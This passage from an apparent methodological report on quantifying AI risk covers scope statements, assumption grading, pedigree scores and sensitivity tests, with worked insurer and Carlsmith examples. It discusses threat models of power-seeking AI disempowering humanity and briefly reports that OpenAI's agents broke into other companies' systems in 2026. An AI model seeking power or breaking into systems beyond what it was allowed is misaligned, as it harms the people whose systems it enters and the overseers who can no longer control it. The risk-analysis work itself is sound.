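Jackson and colleagues think such totals are still useful for comparing safeguards but much less useful for setting risk thresholds or assuring people that a system is safe. Suppose a power company models two ways in which attackers using AI could black out a city next year. It puts the risk at 2% for an attack through its own control room and 1% for an attack through a supplier, or about 3% in total. A new login system would halve the control-room risk, lowering the total by one percentage point. Training the supplier's staff would halve the supplier risk, lowering the total by half a point. If the two cost the same, the login system is the better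 buy. This holds however many routes the company has missed, as long as neither measure affects them.

A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. Suppose the regulator tolerates a risk of up to 5%. The company can't use its 3% to show that it complies, because the routes it missed could add another four points. If the limit were 2%, the same model would be enough to show that the company had failed, assuming its two estimates were sound.

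Leaving out some kinds of consequences can also make a model rank threats wrongly. Lathrop and colleagues describe a major model whose builders did this to save a lot of analysis. It significantly distorted the model's ranking of threats, and the builders did not make that clear to users. If analysts count only deaths, for example, an attack that wipes out a million people's savings without killing anyone will come last.

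Leaving out routes can cause a similar problem. Suppose the power company is also considering spare transformers, which would cut the risk from every route by a quarter. They would cut the risk from the two modelled routes by 0.75 points, so the login system still looks better. But if the missed routes add four points of risk, the transformers would cut the total by 1.75 points and be clearly better. They become the better choice once the missed routes add more than one point. Partial models therefore tend to undervalue general precautions, whose main advantage is that they also work against dangers nobody thought of.

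### Catastrophes that build up slowly

A modeller's definition of harm can exclude a whole class of routes to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, very advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

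Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 defined a catastrophe as a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Anyone who applies that definition strictly will put the probability of a purely accumulative catastrophe at zero, whatever the evidence. Readers who see only the final figure won't know that it follows from the definition.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has spread through democracies. None of this threatens humanity's survival by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments struggling with crises at home fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. An analyst who looked only for decisive events might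 record the cyberattack but miss the years of damage that made it fatal.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route without a disaster, in which people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI until they have no realistic way of taking them back.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but weak evidence that people couldn't recover. Kasirzadeh also gives no probability for the 2040 scenario, so modellers can't use it to work out how much they underestimate the risk by leaving such routes out. Critics may add that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Modellers can fairly leave these harms out for that reason, but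 they should say that they have done so.

Kasirzadeh groups Carlsmith with the writers on decisive catastrophe, which is only partly fair. Steps 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's model add up the effects of many AI systems, and he put less emphasis than some others on a sudden leap in AI abilities. The 2040 scenario would still fall outside his model because it doesn't depend on AI systems seeking power.

### What a scope statement should contain

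An adequate scope statement for an AI risk model should include:

- the harm, with a threshold that an outsider could check, and whether harm that builds up gradually counts;
- the causes included, the main causes left out, and the reasons for leaving them out (lack of time is an acceptable reason if the modeller admits it);
- the start and end dates, and whether the AI has to arrive or the harm has to happen by the end date;
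- every condition, with the modeller's probability for it, so that readers can do conversions like the ones above;
- whether the figure is total or added risk and, if it is added risk, the baseline;
- the decisions the figure can support, and any obvious ones it can't;
- a rough guess at how much the missing routes could add, and whether they could change a ranking.

For Carlsmith's 2021 model, the statement could be quite short:

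> This is one person's estimate, made in April 2021, of the total probability that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and that this will be an existential catastrophe. It factors in a 65% probability that such systems will become feasible by then. It excludes people's misuse of AI, catastrophes from AI that does not seek power, and anything after 2070. Routes that bypass one of the estimate's six steps might add a percentage point or two. The estimate is meant to help people disagree productively, and nobody should use it to certify an AI system as safe.

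Nearly all of this is in Carlsmith's report, but a reader has to collect it from several places, and the exclusion of misuse is in a footnote near the end.

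## Explicit assumptions and how to grade them

Suppose an insurer covers a country's hospitals against hackers who use AI to break in, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Its analysts want to estimate next year's losses. They expect 20 criminal groups to make 50 attempts each, 2% of attempts to succeed, and each success to cost $5 million. The total is 20 × 50 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million.

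The 2% is the product of the probabilities of three steps: an employee clicks a link in a fraudulent email (20%), an AI agent gets from that employee's computer to the patient records (20%), and the hospital has no usable backup (50%). The scope is clear and the arithmetic is right, but the insurer could still run out of money if its analysts relied on a false assumption.

### Facts, values and methods

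Many of the analysts' assumptions are about facts. For example, they assume that hospitals won't improve their defences during the year, and by December it will be clear whether they were right.

Factual evidence alone cannot settle an assumption about values. At step 6 of his model, Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. That estimate depends partly on how much worse a future run by AI systems would be than one run by people. Someone who thinks machines might be worthy successors to humanity could reject the estimate without disputing any facts.

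Assumptions about method concern how to get from the evidence to an answer. Few people understand both hacking and AI well, so some modellers have asked language models to play the experts and used their estimates as inputs. This assumes the estimates are about as good as a human expert's. The specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted to test that assumption, but some worried about using AI to estimate the dangers of AI. Another assumption in most current models is that uncertain inputs vary independently, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified.

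Sorting assumptions this way is useful because different people can settle disputes about each kind. A security engineer can say whether hospital defences are likely to improve, but has no special authority on whether a future run by machines would be bad.

The analysts may make an assumption without knowing it. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* points out that a probability can depend on tacit beliefs about how a system works, even if the analyst has stated no assumptions. The insurer's 20% probability of a click comes from test emails that hospitals sent to their own staff, so the analysts have tacitly assumed that criminals' emails are no more persuasive than the tests. That is doubtful if criminals use AI to write their emails.

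Data can contain assumptions too. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, note that accident investigators find different causes depending on their theory of how accidents happen. Similarly, public databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI was involved, so an analyst who used them to count AI-assisted attacks would find hardly any, even if there were many.

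### How likely an assumption is to fail, and what happens then

A long list of assumptions can be nearly useless, because it mixes the ones that could invalidate the analysis with ones that hardly matter. In question E2 of the Society for Risk Analysis test, Lathrop and colleagues therefore ask whether the analysts have evaluated the risk that each significant assumption departs from reality in an important way, and whether they have told the decision makers.

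Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher who helped write the test, had named this "assumption deviation risk" in 2013. Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues explain in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment* that it includes how far reality could depart from the assumption, how likely that is, how it would affect the consequences, and how good the knowledge behind these judgements is. A simple what-if calculation gives only the effect on the consequences.

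Bani-Mustafa and colleagues developed their method for a nuclear plant at risk of flooding, but it also works for the insurer. Suppose the insurer has $180 million in reserve. If nothing else changed, each group could make 90 attempts instead of 50 before losses reached that amount, so the assumption has a margin of 80%. The insurer's security experts think AI agents might let each group make 100 attempts. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues measure the deviation as the believed true value minus the assumed value, divided by the assumed value, which here is (100 − 50) ÷ 50 = 100%. The deviation is larger than the margin, so the insurer would run out of money if each group made 100 attempts.

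They then sort assumptions into three levels. A "very critical" assumption rests on weak knowledge and could push the risk over the safety limit if it failed, so analysts need to study it further. A "not very critical" one has moderate support and could well be wrong, but the risk would stay within the limit. Analysts can rely on it unless several other assumptions are also "not very critical". A "not critical" one has strong support and either is unlikely to fail or wouldn't affect the decision if it did.

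The method has two weaknesses for AI risk. It puts any assumption with up to a 20% chance of being false in its lowest band, which seems lenient when the harm is a catastrophe. It also covers only assumptions that change a number in the model, so it can't account for an attack route that the analysts left out.

To be safe, analysts often use conservative assumptions, which deliberately overstate a risk. This is reasonable when they only need to show that the risk is below a limit. But Bani-Mustafa and colleagues warn that it can lead to bad choices between options. Suppose fraudulent emails really cost the insurer $40 million a year and break-ins through hospitals' suppliers cost $60 million. The analysts cautiously estimate the email losses at $80 million but estimate the supplier losses realistically. If the insurer can afford to halve only one of these losses, it will choose the emails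 and save $20 million instead of the $30 million it could have saved on the suppliers.

### Equal probabilities, unequal knowledge

Two of the insurer's inputs are 20%, but they deserve different amounts of trust. The figure for clicking is based on staff clicking on 1,000 of 5,000 test emails, while the figure for reaching the patient records is based on the AI agent succeeding in one of five laboratory trials.

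Now suppose each input gets five more trials, three of them successful. The figure for clicking becomes 1,003 out of 5,005, which is still 20%. The figure for reaching the records becomes 4 out of 10, or 40%, which would double the expected loss to $200 million. If the insurer had to bet on both events today, it should accept the same odds on each. But it should pay for more laboratory trials before more test emails, and keep a larger reserve until it has the results.

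*Moving beyond probabilities* (Askeland, Flage and Aven, 2017) reports that many security experts avoid probabilities altogether because they don't think anyone can determine meaningful ones. But hospitals need some idea of what is likely in order to decide which defences to buy first. One way to meet the experts' objection is to report a probability with its strength of knowledge, meaning how well the evidence supports it.

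Flage and Aven proposed a scale for this in 2009, originally as a scale of uncertainty.

| Aspect | Weak knowledge | Strong knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Poor, with no model or one that predicts badly | Good, with models that are as accurate as the analysis needs |
| Assumptions | Strong simplifications | Very reasonable |
| Data | Missing or unreliable | Plentiful and reliable |
| Experts | Disagree | Broadly agree |

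Knowledge is strong only if all four entries in the right-hand column apply, weak if any entry in the middle column applies, and moderate otherwise.

Goerlandt and Reniers objected that assessors could reasonably disagree about what "between" means. If the experts agree and the assumptions are reasonable, but there are no data and the models predict badly, one assessor might say "weak" and another "moderate". Flage and Aven responded in 2017 by grading each aspect as weak, moderate or strong and using the lowest grade as the overall rating. This is clearer but very strict, since 65 of the 81 possible combinations of grades are weak overall and only one is strong.

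Goerlandt and Reniers also found that the new rule can lower a rating when an analyst does extra work. An analyst who has strong data, experts and assumptions but uses no model gets an overall rating of "strong". If the analyst then adds a crude model as a check, the rating drops to "weak", even though the earlier evidence is unchanged.

The strict rule is especially unhelpful for AI risk, where nearly every important input would count as weak. Publishing the four grades separately is better because readers can then see whether the problem is missing data, which someone could collect, or disagreement among experts, which may last for years.

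### Pedigree scores

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, devised a more detailed scheme called NUSAP, named after the five things they thought people should know about a number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The assessment is a judgement of reliability, such as "optimistic". The pedigree is a set of scores from 0 to 4 for how someone produced the number. PBL, the Netherlands' environmental assessment agency, explains the scheme in its guidance on uncertainty and gives a pedigree scale for emissions data as an example.

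| Score | Closeness to the quantity wanted | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments and large direct samples | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same thing over a long period |
| 3 | Good measure | Field data or small direct samples | Reliable method in an established field, or best practice in a young one | Independent measurements of something closely related |
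| 2 | Correlated but different | Models or indirect measurements | Acceptable, but with limited agreement on its reliability | Measurements that aren't independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The insurer could describe its laboratory result with 20 as the numeral and "per cent of break-ins in which an AI agent reaches the patient records" as the unit. The spread would be about 0.5% to 72%, which is a standard 95% confidence interval for one success in five trials. The assessment would be "optimistic", because the trials used last year's AI. The pedigree scores would be 2 for closeness (a laboratory isn't a hospital), 3 for empirical basis, 1 for method and 0 for validation.

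That totals 6 points out of 16. The figure for clicking, with a spread of 19% to 21%, might score 3, 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 13. Most of Carlsmith's parameters would get 1 for empirical basis, because they are educated guesses, and 0 for validation.

PBL adds up the scores in this way, which is the mistake with ordinal scores described earlier. It does no harm here because the figure for clicking scores higher on every criterion.

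PBL recommends combining pedigree with a measure of how much each input affects the result, since a poorly supported input matters little if the result hardly depends on it. It also suggests showing the highest and lowest scores experts gave, so that an average doesn't hide their disagreement.

*A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, by Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, applies pedigree scores to assumptions that may reflect the analysts' values. The three researchers tried the method on two Dutch environmental indicators, one of them deaths and emergency hospital admissions from ozone, and listed weak links in the calculations. According to PBL's page on the method, the results can depend on who takes part and how the facilitator runs the session. The method also gives no clear answer when participants disagree widely about the scores, as they usually would with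 AI risk.

### A register of four assumptions

The insurer can record all of this in a register. The evidence below is invented, like the rest of the example, and each loss is calculated as if the other three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Evidence | Strength of knowledge | Annual loss if false | Event that triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 20 groups have the skill to attack hospitals, even with AI | Small studies of novices using last year's AI | Weak: few data, and experts disagree | $250 million, if 60 novice groups join in and succeed half as often | Novices with AI complete a realistic attack in a new study |
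| Each group makes 50 attempts a year | Security firms' reports on last year's attacks | Moderate: good understanding, but incomplete counts | $200 million, if AI agents double the attempts | Hospitals detect 50% more attempts than in the same month last year |
| An AI agent reaches the records in 20% of break-ins | One success in five laboratory trials | Weak: few data, and no check in a real hospital | $200 million, if the true figure is 40% | A developer releases a significantly more capable AI |
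| Hospitals' defences stay the same | Signed budgets with no major upgrades | Strong: reliable data, and experts agree | $50 million, if better backups halve successful attacks | The government funds new backups |

The insurer should look hardest at the first and third rows, where knowledge is weak and the loss would exceed its $180 million reserve. More laboratory trials would cost little compared with a $100 million error. The insurer can check the assumption about defences later, because it will be better off if that assumption is false.

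Reading the rows one at a time can understate the loss, because a much better AI could falsify the first three assumptions together. It could make novices competent, double every group's attempts and let 40% of attempts reach the records. The 20 skilled groups would then carry out 80 successful attacks and the 60 novice groups 120. At $5 million each, the loss would be $1 billion, ten times the original estimate and four times the largest figure in the table.

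The register also needs an entry for value judgments. The $5 million covers only the financial cost of a successful attack and gives no weight to patients who die because a hospital postpones surgery. That is natural for an insurer, but a health ministry that borrowed the $100 million figure would adopt the same assumption, probably without meaning to.

### When to review the assumptions

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured a system much like this register. It would record the evidence for each parameter's assumptions and the confidence in them, so that the people maintaining the model could see which assumptions to check when news arrived. The participants suggested watching threat intelligence, incident databases and AI companies' logs of how attackers use their systems.

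They didn't agree on how often to update a model, but generally thought that updates should follow changes in the evidence, not just the calendar. Their examples included a significantly more capable AI, a new kind of attack campaign, a new capability test and the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule would be too slow when AI is advancing quickly and would waste effort when nothing important has changed.

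The events of 2026 support reviewing assumptions more than once a year. A modeller might have assumed in January that every AI-assisted attack has a human attacker behind it. By the end of the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. With an annual review, the modeller would have kept using a false assumption until the following January.

Eisinger, Hafver and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Assumptions in Climate Risk Assessments Using Assumption-Based Planning*, recommend monitoring assumptions over time and preparing strategies for when they fail. Their reason is more practical, because any risk assessment contains so many assumptions that fully assessing how each might fail quickly becomes infeasible. Poor treatment of assumptions isn't unique to AI risk models. The paper's preliminary finding is that flood risk assessments don't treat them adequately either, which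 makes it hard to tell how new knowledge affects the results.

If a trigger is as vague as "a major advance in AI", a modeller can avoid redoing the work by saying that the latest advance wasn't major. This is why the trigger for attempts in the insurer's register includes a number. Gradual changes may never set off a trigger, so it makes sense to keep an annual review as well. Somebody also has to see the evidence, and only the AI companies have the usage logs. A detailed register of hospitals' weaknesses would also be useful to criminals. Workshop participants supported publishing the general findings and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

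### Cremer and Kemp on hidden assumptions

A register can't help with assumptions that modellers have built into their definitions. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that this is common in research on existential risk. They say that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field. It combines transhumanism (the view that exploring posthuman forms of life has value), total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). They think few members of the public hold this combination of views, and cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

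The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". His fuller account includes a permanent halt in technological progress. As Cremer and Kemp point out, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

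Later definitions mention only the loss of humanity's "potential" or "expected value". Cremer and Kemp think this can make matters worse, because the values are still there but harder to see. Toby Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify threats to their potential before they know what it is. They also object that the definitions don't specify how much potential has to be lost, so two analysts could classify the same future differently.

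Cremer and Kemp's AI example is about facts as well as values. Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk this century, and they doubt that the survey of machine learning researchers behind his estimate is good enough evidence. Ord also advises supporting research on aligned AI instead of delaying or stopping AI development, and they say this seems to assume that nobody can stop the technology. That may be a fair criticism of the advice, but it doesn't affect whether his probability is right.

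Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. That definition would be much easier to apply, but it would leave out permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith defined existential catastrophe, and none of his six steps requires humanity to die out, but the same paper states that he gives no definition of existential risk and describes disempowerment that ends in extinction. This misreading lends some support to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the term confuses people.

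Some of the sharpest replies to the paper came in the comments on Cremer's post about it, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. One reader thought the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued and left out the other side's answers, particularly the case for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Cremer wrote that some senior researchers had tried to prevent publication for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that they welcomed such criticism.

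Another reader objected to the paper's suggestion that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might accept a future without industry. The reader wrote that nearly half of all children might die in such a future. Someone replied that the point was that some moral codes would tolerate this and others wouldn't. That is a fair defence of stating one's values openly. But the objection also shows that some "techno-utopian" conclusions, such as the desirability of vaccines, have much wider support than the transhumanist philosophy behind them.

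The complaint about ambiguity has held up better. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) surveys possible definitions and says that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". One choice Greaves discusses is whether to define the loss in terms of potential or expected value.

Cremer and Kemp criticise definitions like Carlsmith's, which depend on the value of possible futures. But Carlsmith put most of the value judgement in step 6, so someone who rejects his values can stop at step 5, take the 5.4% probability of disempowerment, and decide for themselves how bad that would be.

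## Sensitivity testing of a model's inputs

Some laboratories make flu viruses more transmissible or more deadly to study them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who did such experiments on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data and concluded that a pandemic would happen once every 33 billion years. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, Fouchier argued that his laboratory took special safety precautions.

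Beard, Rowe and Fox point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) that both sides used the same simple model. The modeller estimates the probability that somebody catches the virus in the laboratory and the probability that biosecurity then fails, and multiplies the two. The answers still differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so one was over ten million times the other.

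The structure was the same, so the whole gap came from the parameters. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later and much more detailed assessment, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic from this kind of research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That range is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate than to Fouchier's, but the top is still 50 times the bottom.

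Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the result changes. Changes to structure raise problems of their own, but there are standard tests for inputs.

### Changing one input at a time

The insurer from the previous section expected AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to cost it $100 million next year and had $180 million in reserve. To test the model, its analysts choose a plausible low and high value for each input. They set one input to its low value, leave the others at their original estimates, and record the resulting loss. They do the same with the high value, then reset that input and move on to the next.

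| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an employee clicks the link | 20% | 19% to 21% | $95 million to $105 million |
| Chance that the AI agent reaches the records | 20% | 0.5% to 72% | $2.5 million to $360 million |
| Chance that the hospital has no usable backup | 50% | 40% to 60% | $80 million to $120 million |
| Attempts per criminal group | 50 | 25 to 100 | $50 million to $200 million |

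Only the AI agent's success rate and the number of attempts can push the loss above the reserve. The analysts can also work backwards from the reserve. If nothing else changes, the insurer runs out of money once the agent reaches the records in more than 36% of break-ins.

Changing one input at a time takes little effort and is easy to follow, but it doesn't show what happens when several inputs change together. The loss is $160 million with 80 attempts per group, and $150 million with a 30% success rate for the agent. The insurer could afford either loss, but the two changes together would bring the loss to $240 million.

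The test also depends on the range analysts choose for each input. Overconfident analysts will choose narrow ranges, which may make the inputs they are most wrong about look unimportant. Someone as sure of the laboratory precautions as Fouchier might have varied that input only slightly and found that it hardly changed the result.

### Changing everything at once

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value is. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The insurer could then count how often the loss exceeded $180 million.

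*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al., 2025) uses simulation in this way. Experts estimate the probability of each step, the modellers fit distributions to those estimates, and the simulation produces a range for the expected annual damage.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Suppose a harm occurs only if two steps both happen, and the modeller thinks the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two inputs are independent, there are four equally likely results:

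- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The mean is 25% and the median is 9%. Reporting only the mean would hide that the risk is below 10% in three cases out of four and very high in the other.

More draws make a simulation's results more precise but don't improve the input distributions. If the analysts made up those distributions, running the model five million times will give very precise results that are still based on made-up inputs.

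The computer also draws each input independently unless the modeller specifies correlations. This is a problem for AI. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Five inputs have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. Modellers would have to estimate these correlations too, and the estimates could be too uncertain to be worth including.

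### Finding where the uncertainty comes from

A simulation shows how widely results vary, but not which inputs cause the variation. Analysts can identify those inputs with a variance-based test, a form of global sensitivity analysis. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and in the two-step case it is 0.1056.

Suppose the modeller could learn the true probability of step 1. If it were 10%, the expected result would be 5%. If it were 90%, the expected result would be 45%. The variance of those two equally likely values is 0.04, or 38% of the total. This 38% is the first-order Sobol' index for step 1. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) defines it as the part of the variance that one input explains on its own. In symbols, it is

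S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

where X is the input and Y is the result.

Step 2 also accounts for 38%. The remaining 24% comes from an interaction between the two steps, because the probability of one step affects the result more when the other step is likely. A one-at-a-time test cannot show this interaction.

Analysts often also report a total index, which adds all of an input's interactions to its own share. Here the total index is 62% for each step. The two sum to 124% because both include the interaction between the steps, and *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) argues that this double counting makes total indices harder to interpret.

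A variance-based test usually needs a very large number of model runs. Analysts can easily run a six-step chain that many times, but they may have to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. Learning about one also gives information about the others, so the indices no longer show clearly which inputs the spread came from.

The results are also easy to misread. An input's index shows how much its uncertainty contributes to uncertainty about the result, which is a poor guide to where a safeguard would help most. The insurer's figure for clicking would have an index close to zero, because 5,000 test emails give a precise estimate of it, but staff training that halved the number of clicks would still halve the losses.

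### Sharing out responsibility with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Players join the team one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. The same method can be applied to a risk model by treating its inputs as the players.

In the insurer's $1 billion case, a much better AI brings in 60 novice groups, doubles every group's attempts and doubles the agent's chance of reaching the records. Made one at a time, these changes add $150 million, $100 million and $100 million. That leaves $550 million of the $900 million increase unexplained. The table shows how much each change adds, in millions of dollars, for all six orders in which the changes can be made.

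| Order | Novice groups | More attempts | Better access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, attempts, access | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Groups, access, attempts | 150 | 500 | 250 |
| Attempts, groups, access | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Attempts, access, groups | 600 | 100 | 200 |
| Access, groups, attempts | 300 | 500 | 100 |
| Access, attempts, groups | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 350 | 275 | 275 |

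The three averages add up to exactly $900 million. Without them, an analyst could make any of the changes look most or least important by choosing the order.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies Shapley values to models of real kinds of cyberattack. It divides the change in total risk among the factors in each model, first for the best AI systems of the time and then for a hypothetical AI that gets top scores on the benchmarks. The language models that supplied some of the estimates sometimes predicted that AI would slightly lower a factor, because AI tools add friction for the attacker. Such a decrease can have a negative Shapley value.

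The same method can divide up variance, and the shares are then called Shapley effects. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that if the inputs are independent, each one gets its own Sobol' index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. In the two-step case, each input gets 38% plus half of 24%, or 50%. Shapley effects also work with correlated inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) describes how they divide a group's joint contribution among its inputs.

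Dividing it this way is a convention, however, and doesn't show what causes what. An input that does nothing by itself can receive a share because it is correlated with one that matters. The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs, since ten inputs have 1,024 possible combinations.

### A survey that seemed to shrink the risk

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's 2022 contest, is the best-known attempt to run these tests on Carlsmith's model. Bates claimed that forecasters had overestimated the risk almost tenfold because they ignored the uncertainty in their inputs.

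Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey followed Carlsmith's steps, adapted to the contest's question, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

| Step, given AGI and all earlier steps | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
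| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The problem grows until AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
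| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates attributed almost all of the difference between the two groups to the fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. A one-at-a-time test suggests that this is an exaggeration. Changing only that step in the first column to the experts' 75.9% raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%. That is the largest effect of any step, but it accounts for only a little over half of the gap.

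The simulation then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to study why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer randomly picked one respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the six answers together. About 51% of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the simulated risks, calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

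Bates explained the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% by arguing that high and low answers don't cancel out in a chain of probabilities. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of about 1%. A high answer at the next step can't raise that product, because even a probability of 100% only multiplies it by one.

Both the 18.7% and the 1.6% cover only AGI that escapes human control, and both assume that someone builds AGI. A later essay by the same author uses the same survey to report a 17.8% risk of catastrophe, but that figure also includes catastrophes that people cause deliberately. For loss of control alone, the later essay gives 9.7%, about half of 18.7%. The survey responses were the same, so the difference must come from the calculation.

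### Why the mean did not fall

When inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. In the two-step case, each step has a mean of 50%, and 50% × 50% = 25%, which is also the mean of the four results. Low values pull most of the results below the mean, but the rare high results offset them exactly.

One commenter on the essay predicted that the survey would behave the same way, and the author found that it did. The ordinary means of the answers to the six questions multiply to 9.74%, and the ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated risks was 9.65%, so adding uncertainty barely changed the mean. The small difference is probably due to missing answers.

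The apparent fall came from the choice of average. Both the 18.7% and the 1.6% rely on the geometric mean of odds. For two probabilities, this is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back into a probability, where the odds are the probability divided by one minus itself. It gives more weight to extreme answers than an ordinary mean does. For 50% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 74.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 91%. For 50% and 1%, they are 25.5% and 9%.

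Most answers about individual steps were high, so the geometric mean of odds gave higher averages than the ordinary mean, and their product was 18.7%. Most of the simulated risks were low, so their geometric mean of odds was only 1.6%. Ordinary means would have given about 9.7% with either method. In the two-step case, the geometric mean of odds is about 12.5%, half the ordinary mean of 25%.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few unusual answers. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the result from 1.6% to about 7%.

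### When inputs move together

The mean of a product of two inputs equals the product of their means only if the inputs are uncorrelated. Otherwise, their covariance must be added, which is positive if the inputs tend to be high together. Suppose the two steps are perfectly correlated, so that both are 10% or both are 90%, with equal probability. The result is then either 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41%, compared with 25% if the steps were uncorrelated. If one step is always high when the other is low, the result is always 9%.

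Correlation can matter even more in a longer chain. One commenter imagined two forecasters, one giving 10% to each of six steps and the other giving 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking one forecaster's estimate at random for each step, as the simulation did, lowers the mean to 2.6%. This treats their disagreements on the six steps as unrelated, when they probably all come from a single disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

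The author replied by calculating the risk for each respondent separately, without mixing different people's answers.

| Method | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mix respondents' answers at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Mixing the answers had cut the ordinary mean nearly in half. The author agreed that correlation was the strongest objection to the method. But the correlations between most questions looked modest, and the author thought an error of around 50% was tolerable when people were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

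Keeping each person's answers together isn't obviously better than mixing answers across people. Mixing loses information if someone gives high answers throughout because they have noticed something that makes every step more likely, but it removes a bias if they are just gloomy by temperament. A modeller can't tell from the survey which is the case, so they should report both versions, particularly when one mean is almost twice the other.

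### Which average should guide a decision

The choice of average mattered because the Future Fund's prize for lowering its estimate began at 7%, which put the 1.6% well inside the prize range and the 9.65% outside it.

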